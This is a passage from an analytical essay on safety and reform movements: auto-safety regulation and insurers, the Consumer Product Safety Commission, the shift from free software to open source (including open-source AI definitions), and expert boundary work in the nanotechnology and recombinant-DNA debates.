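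In 1969 Haddon left the government to run the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The move gave one of the movement's founders a secure post outside government, with money for crash research and no need to please carmakers. The institute now crash-tests new models and publishes ratings, and NHTSA has followed its lead in deciding which new technologies to rate.

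The insurers mattered most when the government changed sides. Nader's allies had lawyers and publicity, but State Farm could pay for years of litigation against a federal agency and the whole car industry, and nobody could dismiss it as hostile to business. State Farm and other insurers also bought cars with air bags, which gave Ford a reason to keep making them. Much of this history comes from Albaum, who was an insurance executive and sat on the institute's board. He discloses both roles, and the court records and sales figures do not depend on his account.

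Few safety movements have an ally like insurers, a rich industry that loses money when the product hurts people and can measure the losses. But insurers gain less from safety than it first appears, because premiums tend to fall along with claims.

### How many lives?

Between 1966 and 2002, the death rate for occupants of cars and light trucks in the United States fell from 4.57 to 1.25 per 100 million miles driven. The rate for all road users, including pedestrians, fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024.

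The law explains only part of this decline. NHTSA estimated that without any new safety equipment since 1960, the occupant death rate would still have fallen from 4.61 in that year to 2.18 in 2002, because of factors such as better roads and less drunk driving. By that estimate, the equipment accounts for a little over a quarter of the actual decline. The agency estimated that the equipment saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002, about 284,000 of them through features associated with federal standards.

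Mashaw and Harfst give good reasons to treat the second figure as an upper limit. It assumes that without the standards, carmakers would have kept selling cars with 1960 technology for forty years. But all 18 car technologies in the calculation appeared in some cars before the government required them, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the requirement took effect. Some economists, following Sam Peltzman's work in the 1970s, would subtract more, because drivers who feel safer may take more risks. Later studies have generally found a smaller effect than Peltzman did.

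Regulation still deserves part of the credit. Seat belts account for most of the lives saved, largely because more people began to wear them after the states passed belt laws, and Dole's 1984 rule set off the campaign for those laws. A sound estimate is that the equipment saved roughly 330,000 lives by 2002 and that regulation was responsible for a large share of them, probably well over 100,000 but fewer than 284,000. A more exact estimate would require knowing how many Americans would have died without the 1966 act. Other rich countries provide a partial comparison. Between 2000 and 2013, road deaths per person fell by 31% in the United States, compared with an average of 56% across 19 high-income countries.

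### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

In 1970 a national commission reported that household products killed about 30,000 Americans a year and injured 20 million. Congress responded in 1972 by creating the Consumer Product Safety Commission, with five members and authority over thousands of kinds of products, from toys to lawnmowers. It could set mandatory standards, ban dangerous products and order recalls. Any citizen could petition it for a rule and go to court if it refused.

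The commission wrote few standards in its first years, and courts reviewed its rules as strictly as they reviewed NHTSA's. In 1978 a federal appeals court struck down much of its rule on swimming pool slides. Reagan's budget office wanted to abolish the commission. Congress kept it in 1981 but cut its budget and repealed citizens' right to sue when the commission refused their petitions. Congress also required it to rely on an industry's voluntary standard whenever that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies were likely to comply.

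The last change let manufacturers hold off a federal rule by slightly improving voluntary standards, and they usually have a strong position on the committees that write those standards. In 2003, for example, Stephen Gass, who had invented a table saw that stops within milliseconds of touching skin, petitioned the commission to require such a feature. The main manufacturers opposed him and pointed to their own improved blade guards. They also objected, fairly, that Gass held the patents. In 2025 there was still no federal requirement, although saw blades injured tens of thousands of people a year.

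It is hard to call the commission captured for following the 1981 law. If capture occurred, it occurred in Congress. This possibility shows a weakness in using statutes to measure the public interest, because an industry with enough influence over Congress can change them.

By 2007 the Consumer Product Safety Commission had about 400 employees, down from nearly 1,000 in 1980, and reportedly only one full-time toy tester. That year Mattel and other companies recalled millions of Chinese-made toys, many of them for lead paint. Reporters also found that the commission's acting head and her predecessor had taken trips paid for by industries they regulated. The trips are evidence of access, but showing capture would require linking them to particular decisions.

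In 2008 Congress passed a reform with almost no opposition. It limited lead in children's products, required independent testing, raised the maximum fine from under $2 million to $15 million and created a public database of complaints. For cribs and other infant products, it reversed the 1981 approach by requiring the commission to turn voluntary standards into law and make them stricter where that would further reduce risk. In 2011 the new crib rule banned the sale of cribs with a side that slides down, which the commission had linked to at least 32 infant deaths since 2000. The same year, Congress relaxed some testing and lead rules after small manufacturers complained about the cost. The 1981 requirement still applies to most products other than children's.

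The commission has never had an ally comparable to the car insurers. Its supporters and opponents change with each product, and the supporters are often a few bereaved parents.

In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, although the law allowed removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. A judge reinstated them in June, but in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while the case continued. One of the two Republicans left in August, and the other, Peter Feldman, entered 2026 as the only member of the five-seat commission. His term was due to end that October, though he could stay up to a year longer. The law requires a quorum of at least two, so companies have grounds to challenge any rule he makes alone. The administration also proposed moving the commission's work into the health department, which would require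 an act of Congress. Under Feldman the agency has continued to issue recalls and warnings, many about Chinese goods sold online.

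## Reframing: from free software to open source

The free software movement campaigns for people's freedom to control the programs they use. Although its goal isn't safety, it makes a useful comparison because its volunteers made the product themselves before companies arrived. They attached legal conditions to the software, which companies that later wanted it had to accept. Car safety campaigners, by contrast, had to persuade Congress to impose rules on an industry that already existed.

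Many companies did, but mostly after some of the programmers had reframed the practice by presenting it under a new justification that suited business better. Unlike dilution, reframing can change why people follow the requirements without changing any of them.

### How copyleft works

In 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced that he would write a complete operating system called GNU. Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read and edit, but companies usually sold only the executable, the version that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Stallman called a program free if its users could run, study and change it and pass on copies, even if they had paid for it.

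Stallman could have given up his copyright. But as the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains, a company could then make a few changes and sell the result as a closed product, and its customers would lose the freedom he had intended for them. Copyleft uses copyright to prevent this:

1. The author of a program holds the copyright, so nobody else may copy, change or distribute it without permission.
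2. The author publishes a licence that gives everyone this permission.
3. The licence adds a condition. Anyone who distributes the program, changed or not, must use the same licence and make the source code available.
4. A company that breaks the condition loses its permission, and the author can sue it for copyright infringement.

The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), first published in 1989. Linus Torvalds adopted it in 1992 for Linux, the kernel (the core of an operating system) he had created. In 2003 programmers found Linux inside a Linksys home router that came without source code. Linksys released the code under pressure, and volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, which people still install on routers in place of the manufacturer's software.

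Copyleft also helps programmers whose employers would rather sell their improvements. According to the GNU Project, employers usually release the improved version once they learn that they can lawfully distribute it only as free software.

Permissive licences, such as MIT and BSD, require little more than credit. A company can put the code in a closed product, as Apple did when it built parts of macOS from BSD code. The GNU Project's *Why Copyleft?* quotes a programmer who called his choice of a BSD licence an "act of humility", and replies that doing nothing to defend other people's freedom is weakness. A better argument for permissive licences is that more companies will use the code, which matters when the goal is to establish a common technical standard.

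### A new name for business

In January 1998 Netscape, which was losing the browser market to Microsoft, announced that it would release its browser's source code. Its chief executive credited an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond, who argued that a large, open group of volunteers could write better software than a closed team. Raymond and a few others saw a chance to win over more companies. They met in California in early February and settled on the term "open source", which Christine Peterson had thought of. Peterson ran the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit focused on nanotechnology and AI that hoped free software would make computers more secure.

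The participants remember the problem with the old name differently. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson (2018) recalls that newcomers thought "free" referred to the price, and that nobody objected to the politics. In *The Revenge of the Hackers*, Raymond (1999) thought more damage had come from business people associating free software with communism, fairly or not. He describes a marketing campaign, aimed at the heads of the largest American companies and the newspapers they read, that would offer "pragmatic tales, sweet to managers' and investors' ears" about reliability and cost. In April 1998, a meeting of leading developers, to which Stallman was not invited, adopted the term "open source".

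Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative to look after the term "open source". The organization took its definition from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes Linux with other free programs (Open Source Initiative, 2006), so the conditions on the software hardly changed. The founders also tried to register the term as a certification mark so they could threaten legal action against companies that misused it. They gave up in 1999 because the phrase was too descriptive to register.

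In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman accepts that the two terms cover nearly the same programs, but he objects to the reasons open source gives people for using them. If a closed program works better, an open source enthusiast will ask for a copy, while a free software activist will refuse it and support a free replacement. He argues that people who came for reliability will leave when someone offers them something more reliable. He adds that a program designed to spy on its users does them more harm if it works well.

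In *Shut Up And Show Them The Code*, Raymond (1999) replied to an earlier version of this complaint. He argued that the two camps disagreed about tactics and rhetoric rather than principles, and that the Open Source Initiative had room for people with Stallman's beliefs. In his view, talk of users' rights persuaded programmers but repelled almost everyone else. He admired Stallman's code but called him a fifteen-year disaster as an evangelist to the mainstream. As evidence, he said that over the previous fourteen months the press and large companies had gone from dismissing free software to praising open source.

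The timing is weaker evidence than Raymond suggests. Netscape had made its decision before the new name existed, Linux was already spreading, and many companies wanted an ally against Microsoft. Netscape's decision does show that a practical argument could persuade a company without talk of rights. But this doesn't answer Stallman's concern. He concedes that the approach recruits people but worries about what they will do afterwards.

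### The companies arrive

Microsoft was hostile at first. In 1998 someone leaked Raymond an internal memo that described open source as a threat to the company's revenue. In 2001 its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux a cancer and claimed that a company that used open source software would have to open the rest of its software too. The GPL's condition in fact covers only GPL programs and software built from them, and only when a company distributes them. IBM, which earned its money from computers and services, had less to fear from a free operating system, and said it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001.

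Microsoft changed its attitude as its business changed. It had begun renting out computing power through its cloud service, Azure, where many customers wanted to run Linux. In 2016 it joined the Linux Foundation, the trade association that supports Linux, and in 2018 it bought GitHub, the site where most open source developers keep their code, for $7.5 billion. IBM paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, which sells Linux with technical support.

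Most people who write Linux are now paid to do it. The Linux Foundation reported in 2012 that paid developers did 75% of the work on the kernel. According to a later edition of the same report, quoted in ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016), unpaid developers' share of contributions fell from 14.6% in 2012 to 7.7% in 2016. The report's main explanation was that kernel developers are scarce, so companies soon hire any volunteer who proves capable. LWN, a Linux news site, attributed 6.4% of the changes in the kernel version released in May 2025 to people working without an employer's support, and could not classify another 8.9%. Intel's employees contributed 12.0%, Google's 6.7% and Red Hat's 6.1%. For a version released in February 2026, LWN counted 227 employers whose staff contributed, with Intel again first at 11.1%.

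Linux therefore depends on companies but could survive if any one of them, such as Intel, left. Other projects get much less help. OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of the world's web traffic, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a severe flaw in it in 2014. In a 2024 survey by the company Tidelift, 60% of open source maintainers said they were unpaid.

### How volunteers kept control of their projects

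In her 2003 article *Guarding the Commons*, Siobhán O'Mahony, who studies organizations, examined how volunteer communities protected their work once companies took an interest in it. She showed that programmers who give their code away do not give up their rights to it. They chose licences that stopped others from closing the code, and put public and legal pressure on violators. They formed nonprofit corporations to own the project's assets and shield volunteers from lawsuits. They also registered names and logos, having learned that a licence does not protect a name. In the mid-1990s a man with no part in Linux registered its name as a trademark and asked companies for royalties, and Torvalds obtained the rights only after a legal challenge.

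In 2008 O'Mahony and Beth Bechky described how nonprofit foundations let such communities work with companies. A company needs a partner who can sign contracts and discuss plans, which a mailing list of volunteers can't do. The foundations filled that role while the developers kept the technical decisions. A company that wanted to influence the code usually had to employ people who had earned the other developers' respect. GNOME, which makes a graphical desktop for Linux, also limited employees of any one company to 40% of its foundation's board.

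Companies accepted these limits partly because they didn't want a competitor to control the project. The Linux Foundation gives them more formal power. Its top-tier members each paid $500,000 a year and received board seats, and in 2016 the foundation ended individual members' right to elect directors. The foundation employs Torvalds, who has the final say on what goes into the kernel, but it does not make those decisions itself.

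O'Mahony's evidence comes largely from successful projects that volunteers started. Also in 2008, she and Joel West studied projects that companies started. They found that the companies readily let outsiders read the code but were reluctant to share control over its direction.

### Hosted services and changed licences

The GPL requires a company to share source code only when it distributes copies of the program. If a company runs a modified program on its own servers and customers use it over the internet, it hasn't distributed a copy and can keep its changes secret. In 2007 Stallman's Free Software Foundation issued two new licences. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) covers programs that people use over a network, and version 3 of the GPL deals with devices that block modified software.

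| Licence | Share source when distributing a modified copy? | Share source when offering a modified version as a service? | Let owners of a consumer device install modified versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, BSD | No | No | No |
| GPL version 2 | Yes | No | Disputed |
| GPL version 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AGPL version 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google responded to the AGPL by banning its employees from using code licensed under it. Most projects didn't adopt the license, and cloud companies kept selling access to programs that other people had written.

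This eventually angered smaller companies that had built businesses around their own open source programs. In 2018 MongoDB, which makes a database, replaced the AGPL with a licence that requires anyone selling the program as a service to publish nearly all the software that runs the service. The Open Source Initiative does not recognize this licence as open source. Elastic, which makes a search engine, dropped its permissive licence in 2021. HashiCorp moved its Terraform program to a more restrictive licence in 2023, and Redis, another database company, did the same with its program in 2024. These companies could change the terms because they owned the code or had contributors' permission. Doing the same to Linux would be impractical because thousands of people and companies hold the copyright.

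The companies could not withdraw the versions they had already released. Amazon continued Elastic's program as OpenSearch, other companies continued Terraform as OpenTofu, and Amazon, Google and Oracle backed a continuation of Redis called Valkey. Elastic returned to open source in 2024 and Redis in 2025, both by adding the AGPL as an option. Both had originally used permissive licences, but they chose the AGPL, a strong copyleft licence, mainly because it deters rival cloud companies. HashiCorp kept its restrictions, and IBM bought it in 2025.

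These disputes show that the legal right to continue a program works, and the threat of losing developers may have helped bring two companies back. But continuing a large program takes full-time engineers, and those who could pay for them were mostly other companies.

### A television owner's right to the code

A licence also needs someone to enforce it, and few programmers want to spend years suing a large company. Copyright holders have won in court, though. In 2024, a Paris appeal court ordered the telecommunications company Orange to pay a small developer, Entr'ouvert, €650,000 for breaking the GPL.

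The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit, is trying to extend the right to enforce the GPL to customers. According to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* (2026), the nonprofit bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found Linux inside, but no source code. Vizio sent it six versions of the code in 2019, but the nonprofit says none could be turned into a working program. The nonprofit sued in 2021, arguing that the GPL is a contract that benefits everyone who buys the device. Vizio replied that only copyright holders can enforce the GPL, and quoted one of the nonprofit's own leaders, who had earlier said the same.

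In December 2025, FOSS Force reported that the judge had tentatively sided with the Software Freedom Conservancy. But according to the law firm Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), she sent the case to trial in February 2026 because a jury would have to settle disputed facts about the licence and Vizio's offer to supply the code. The trial was due in August, but the Software Freedom Conservancy later listed it for late 2026.

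The judge has already decided that version 2 of the GPL, which covers Linux, does not require Vizio to let owners reinstall modified software and still have a working television. The Software Freedom Conservancy says it never asked for that, but still argues that buyers are entitled to the scripts used to install the software. Torvalds welcomed the ruling. He thinks version 2 covers access to the source code and gives no control over the hardware. Stallman calls a device that runs only its maker's version of the software a "tyrant", even if all its source code is public.

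Control over the hardware matters because Vizio makes most of its money from what its customers watch. PPC Land reports that in 2022 Vizio made a gross profit of nearly $300 million from advertising and data, compared with $15 million from selling televisions. In 2017 it paid $2.2 million to settle claims that it had recorded what people watched on 11 million televisions without their consent. An owner with the source code could find out how the tracking works, but would have to install a modified version of the software to switch it off.

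### What counts as open-source AI

AI models do not fit definitions written for source code. A company trains a model on a large body of data, which produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and adjust the model but can't see the training data.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition. It requires developers to release the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data can stay private if the developer cannot share it. Critics, including people at the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that nobody can fully study or reproduce a model without its data. The Open Source Initiative answered that some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be published, and that very few models would meet a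 stricter rule. This is a real difficulty, but the rule also accommodates companies that would rather not disclose their data.

Meta objected that the definition was too strict and said that there was no single definition of open-source AI. It had advertised its Llama models as open source, although their licence prohibited some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, which has no such restrictions, but it did not publish the training data or a full account of it. Many people call such models "open-weight". OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few language models that met the definition when the Open Source Initiative tested it.

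The Open Source Initiative could only criticize Meta, because it had never obtained the certification mark that its founders wanted. The label also has legal value, because the European Union's AI Act exempts some models under free and open-source licences from part of its documentation requirements. A company that defines "open source" loosely may therefore gain an exemption as well as goodwill.

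### Victory or absorption

The code and the methods spread almost everywhere. In 2024 the software company Synopsys reported that 96% of the roughly 1,000 commercial programs it had audited contained open source code. Companies also adopted the volunteers' working methods and tools, including Git, which Torvalds wrote in 2005 to track changes to Linux and which most programmers now use.

Copyleft spread less well. WhiteSource, which helps companies check their licences, found copyleft licences on 59% of open source packages in 2012 and 22% in 2021, with permissive licences on the rest. The count gives a package of a few lines the same weight as Linux, and part of the change came from rapid growth in small web programming packages, most of which had permissive licences. Still, new projects increasingly chose permissive licences, which companies that build closed products prefer.

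Users gained the least control. Every Android phone contains Linux, but many owners cannot install a modified version, and the software behind a search engine or social network runs on company servers, where users cannot change it. Stallman predicted something like this, but the new name may not have caused it. Phones and cloud services would have arrived anyway, and a movement that had kept talking about freedom might have had just as little control over them and a smaller body of free code.

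The kernel developers' rejection of version 3 of the GPL, which would have kept manufacturers from locking devices that ran Linux, is better evidence that motives mattered. In 2006 ten leading kernel developers published a statement against a draft, partly because they thought a software licence should not restrict what manufacturers do with their hardware. Many of them worked for companies, but absorption doesn't explain Torvalds's position, because he had never shared Stallman's aims, even in 1992. He wanted people who improved his code to share their improvements, and they did. By the test for co-optation, which compares results with the original demands, he won and Stallman mostly lost. Stallman never softened his demands, so he was not co-opted, but the people who could have enforced them had never agreed to them.

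## Exclusion from expertise: nanotechnology and genetic engineering

Torvalds and the companies rejected Stallman's aims, but nobody denied that he understood software. Some critics don't get that recognition. In exclusion from expertise, incumbents deny that a movement's members speak for the science, and they neither hire those members nor meet the movement's demands. The movement wins no acceptance, in Gamson's sense, although it may still gain something through preemption.

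Exclusion is hard to judge because the established experts may be right. Every scientific field has to reject bad ideas, and a movement with a mistaken theory of the danger will feel just as excluded as one with a sound theory.

### Boundary work

Sociologists usually analyse these disputes as boundary work, a concept Gieryn introduced in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Scientists do boundary work when they publicly distinguish science from non-science by choosing which qualities to attribute to science. They may do this to expand into a subject that another profession claims, to exclude rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudoscientists, or to protect their independence by blaming any harm from their discoveries on the companies and officials who use them.

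One of Gieryn's cases is phrenology, the attempt to read people's character from the shape of their skulls. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe presented it as a science and told audiences to check it by their own observation. His opponents answered that only trained anatomists could judge claims about the brain. Edinburgh University refused him a chair, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely let phrenology into its debates. Respectable psychology later adopted some phrenological ideas but never accepted Combe.

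Scientists did boundary work against phrenologists, and phrenology was wrong, so being excluded this way is no evidence that someone was right. Gieryn doesn't accuse the scientists of bad faith. Boundary work explains how a field excludes people, but whether it should have excluded them depends on the science.

### Drexler's warning

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines that would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together with atomic precision. An assembler that could copy itself might make manufacturing extremely cheap, but it might also escape and multiply until it had consumed most living things, an outcome Drexler called "grey goo". He thought somebody would eventually build assemblers whatever anyone decided, so he wanted people to prepare and argued that the United States and its allies should do the research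 first.

Drexler founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, that drafted safety guidelines. Under a later version, according to the institute, designers should avoid self-replicating machines except in approved and controlled circumstances. Any such machine should depend on something it could not find in nature, such as an unusual material or energy source. Its instructions should be encoded so that a copying error destroys them, which would prevent the machine from evolving. Developers score their own compliance from 0 to 5.

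The guidelines were thoughtful, but they bound nobody. Nobody was building replicators, so a laboratory could comply without changing anything it did.

In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. It defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on structures between about 1 and 100 billionths of a metre, a definition that covered much of existing chemistry and materials science. That April the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay in *Wired* that took seriously the dangers Drexler had described and proposed giving up some lines of research. People who had just won public money for nanotechnology had a reason to distance themselves from Drexler.

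### Fingers, enzymes and water

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. He was also a leading advocate of the federal initiative and had co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes. In 2003 he and Drexler exchanged letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

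Smalley had earlier argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules and press their reactive parts together, while ordinary chemical bonds kept the other atoms in place. The reply was fair because Smalley had described the design badly.

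Smalley's next argument was better. Pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but often not the one you want, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. Living cells solve this with enzymes, large proteins that surround the molecules and guide them. Smalley argued that enzymes work only in water, and that nobody can make silicon or steel that way. A dry assembler would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

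Drexler cited calculations in his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). He argued that precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions and that atoms placed beside the reaction site could replace the water. He also compared his system to a factory with conveyor belts rather than a swarm of roaming robots.

He had few experiments to support this, and it would require extreme accuracy. A speck of diamond two thousandths of a millimetre across contains about a trillion atoms. A machine building it that misplaced one atom in a million would leave about a million faults. The physicist Richard Jones also argued in *Soft Machines* (2004) that small rigid machinery is a poor design because, at the nanometre scale, heat constantly jostles everything and surfaces cling together, whereas cells make use of both effects.

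Smalley therefore had good reason to call assemblers unproven and distant, but he had not shown that they were impossible. Two decades later nobody had built one, which is consistent with his view that building them would be difficult but doesn't settle whether they are possible in principle.

Smalley's last letter turned from chemistry to public fear. He had read essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." The children's fear had no bearing on whether chemistry allows such machines. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, interpret the exchange as boundary work by both men, and also by trade journalists who reduced many uncertain questions to two irreconcilable positions. Drexler presented his ideas as the heirs of a famous 1959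 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman.

The two accounts are compatible. Smalley had a serious scientific case, and he also had a reason to claim more than the evidence supported.

### The study that Congress dropped

In May 2003 the House of Representatives passed the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* by 405 to 19. The bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's term for building with assemblers, was feasible, how soon it might arrive and what research it would need. Such a study also had support outside Drexler's circle. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a report for the research institute RAND, Nelson and Shipbaugh had suggested that an objective assessment could encourage useful work and prevent surprises from abroad.

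The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, objected. One of its officials, Nathan Tinker, made a commercial argument. In Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004), he described telling Senator John McCain's staff that the government should focus on technologies with market potential in the next 15 years or so. He asked what anyone would know after spending $5 million on a feasibility study. The alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, explained the outcome differently. According to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he told a reporter that there was "no interest in the legitimate scientific community" in Drexler's ideas, which is a clear case of boundary work.

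Congress's final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, replaced the study with one on "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules form a structure on their own, as water does when it freezes. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, complained that this made the study useless, because chemists already knew that self-assembly worked.

The exclusion was less complete than the complaint suggests. The law still ordered a study of responsible development, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The committee for the self-assembly study also chose to consider more advanced manufacturing. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but described machines that nobody could yet build. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems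 "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

Drexler got something close to the hearing he had asked for, but its conclusion supported neither man's position. The alliance's lobbying is good evidence of what companies wanted, but weaker evidence that they changed the result. Few of Drexler's supporters ran laboratories, so a committee that wanted experiments was unlikely to direct much money to them.

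### From replicators to nanoparticles

The 2003 law authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. Most of the research that followed was in fields that had existed before they were called nanotechnology. *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011) explains that once funding was tied to the word, those fields had a clear incentive to adopt it. Materials science supplied many of the early products, including stain-resistant trousers. Fields that had only promises gained credibility from sharing a name with fields that had products, which gained some glamour from the association.

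Drexler's supporters often call this a theft. Jones, who took part in the debates on the other side, thinks that account is too simple. A Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, had used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, and the separate fields kept their own leaders and aims throughout. Jones still thinks it a serious mistake to leave Drexler out of the history. The New Atlantis goes further and argues that politicians voted for billions in funding because they believed in molecular manufacturing, and would never have done so for improved everyday products such as trousers. Some speeches in Congress support this, but members also talked a great deal about competing with other countries.

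The safety agenda changed along with the research. Foresight had worried about accidents with replicators and about arms races. By about 2004, most official discussion of safety concerned nanoparticles in products already on sale. A substance can behave differently in the body when its particles are very small, because they have more surface for their weight and can reach places that larger ones can't. In a 2004 report, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and judged self-replicating machines too remote to need rules.

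These priorities were sensible, since workers were breathing nanoparticles and nobody had built a self-replicating nanomachine. The research also found real hazards. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos. American officials later recommended strict exposure limits for workers.

But the new agenda also suited the institutions that adopted it. Toxicologists could study nanoparticles with established methods, and agencies could regulate them under existing laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2011) lists environmental and health concerns next to "maintenance of public confidence" in the technology's safety, which is a different aim from safety itself. Funding was also modest, with the 2003 law giving the Environmental Protection Agency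 less than 1% of the total, although other agencies also funded safety research.

Foresight accepted part of the change. In its later guidelines, it called for early toxicology studies and said that molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines. This concession weakened its most famous warning and did little to improve its standing. Jones points out another reason for suspicion: the people who talked most about the worst dangers were often the technology's greatest enthusiasts. Their warnings that a machine could destroy the world also implied that the machine would work.

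### Biologists who paused their own work

Foresight's guidelines cite the rules for recombinant DNA as a model of successful self-regulation. Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer reported a practical way to insert such DNA into bacteria, which then copied it as they multiplied. Other biologists quickly asked for the materials, and some worried that a common gut bacterium might come to carry genes from a tumour virus.

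In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Cohen and Boyer were among the signatories. Berg had already postponed his own experiment. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

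About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume genetic engineering experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. The precautions included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments.

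The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were binding on academic scientists because a university that broke them could lose its grants. They did not apply to companies working with their own money.

The organizers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. This made agreement easier because it narrowed a broad public question to laboratory accidents, on which biologists were the obvious experts. This kind of boundary work protects a profession's independence.

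### Cambridge, Congress and the companies

Some people refused to accept that boundary. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, and two of its own biologists, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, opposed it. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held televised hearings, and the city council asked for a three-month pause. It then appointed a review board of residents, most of whom were not scientists.

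The board heard witnesses on both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with extra safeguards, and the council made this law in February. The ordinance covered everyone in the city, including private companies, which the federal rules did not cover. These residents followed a scientific argument well enough to fill a gap the experts had left, although Combe's opponents had thought the public too ignorant to follow one. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, partly because companies there knew what the rules were.

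Congress considered more than a dozen bills to make the guidelines apply to everyone. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission, which would have taken the decisions away from NIH. Scientists, including some who had signed the 1974 letter, lobbied hard against the bills. They argued that new evidence showed the risks were smaller than they had feared, and that a law would be hard to revise. Kennedy dropped his bill in late 1977, and none of the others passed.

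NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Companies were commercializing the technique during the same period. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976, two years after signing the letter, and its shares more than doubled in price within an hour of going on sale in October 1980.

Whether commerce caused the relaxation is disputed. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientific competition and industrial interest shaped how experts judged the hazards. But the evidence had also changed. In experiments published in 1979, NIH scientists gave mice living bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice did not become infected. No one has documented an outbreak caused by the kind of recombinant DNA research the guidelines covered. Relaxing laboratory precautions therefore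 looks mostly justified, even if some of its advocates stood to gain.

Critics with broader concerns had asked who would own altered organisms and whether armies would use them, questions that better data on gut bacteria could not answer. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms, in a case about an oil-eating bacterium. While the scientists at Asilomar kept weapons off the agenda, the Soviet Union was building a secret programme to develop weapons with the new genetics.

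### Asilomar after fifty years

About 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for an anniversary meeting. The organizers invited ethicists, historians, lawyers and security specialists as well as biologists. The programme covered weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of altered organisms outside laboratories. This choice of subjects was an implicit criticism of the first meeting's scope.

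Admirers of the 1975 meeting stress that scientists took the rare step of stopping valuable work before anyone had been hurt. Critics such as Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study science and democracy, had argued for years that it set a bad precedent by letting researchers decide which questions counted. Both descriptions are accurate. A broader meeting in 1975 might have produced no agreement, but another body could have taken up the omitted subjects. The most likely one was Kennedy's commission, which was defeated.

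### Who could stop the work

The biologists who raised the alarm in 1974 controlled work that their field needed. They had invented the methods, ran leading laboratories and could persuade the colleagues who reviewed grants and papers. If they paused, much of the field did too, and anyone who wanted to resume had to deal with their concerns. AI researchers whose skills are scarce may have some of the same leverage.

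Drexler had no comparable control. His vision helped attract money and recruits, including Smalley, but he couldn't withdraw it once people had read the book, and chemists could make nanotubes without him. He also had no experiments to suspend, so even if everyone who agreed with him had stopped work, it would not have delayed any product.

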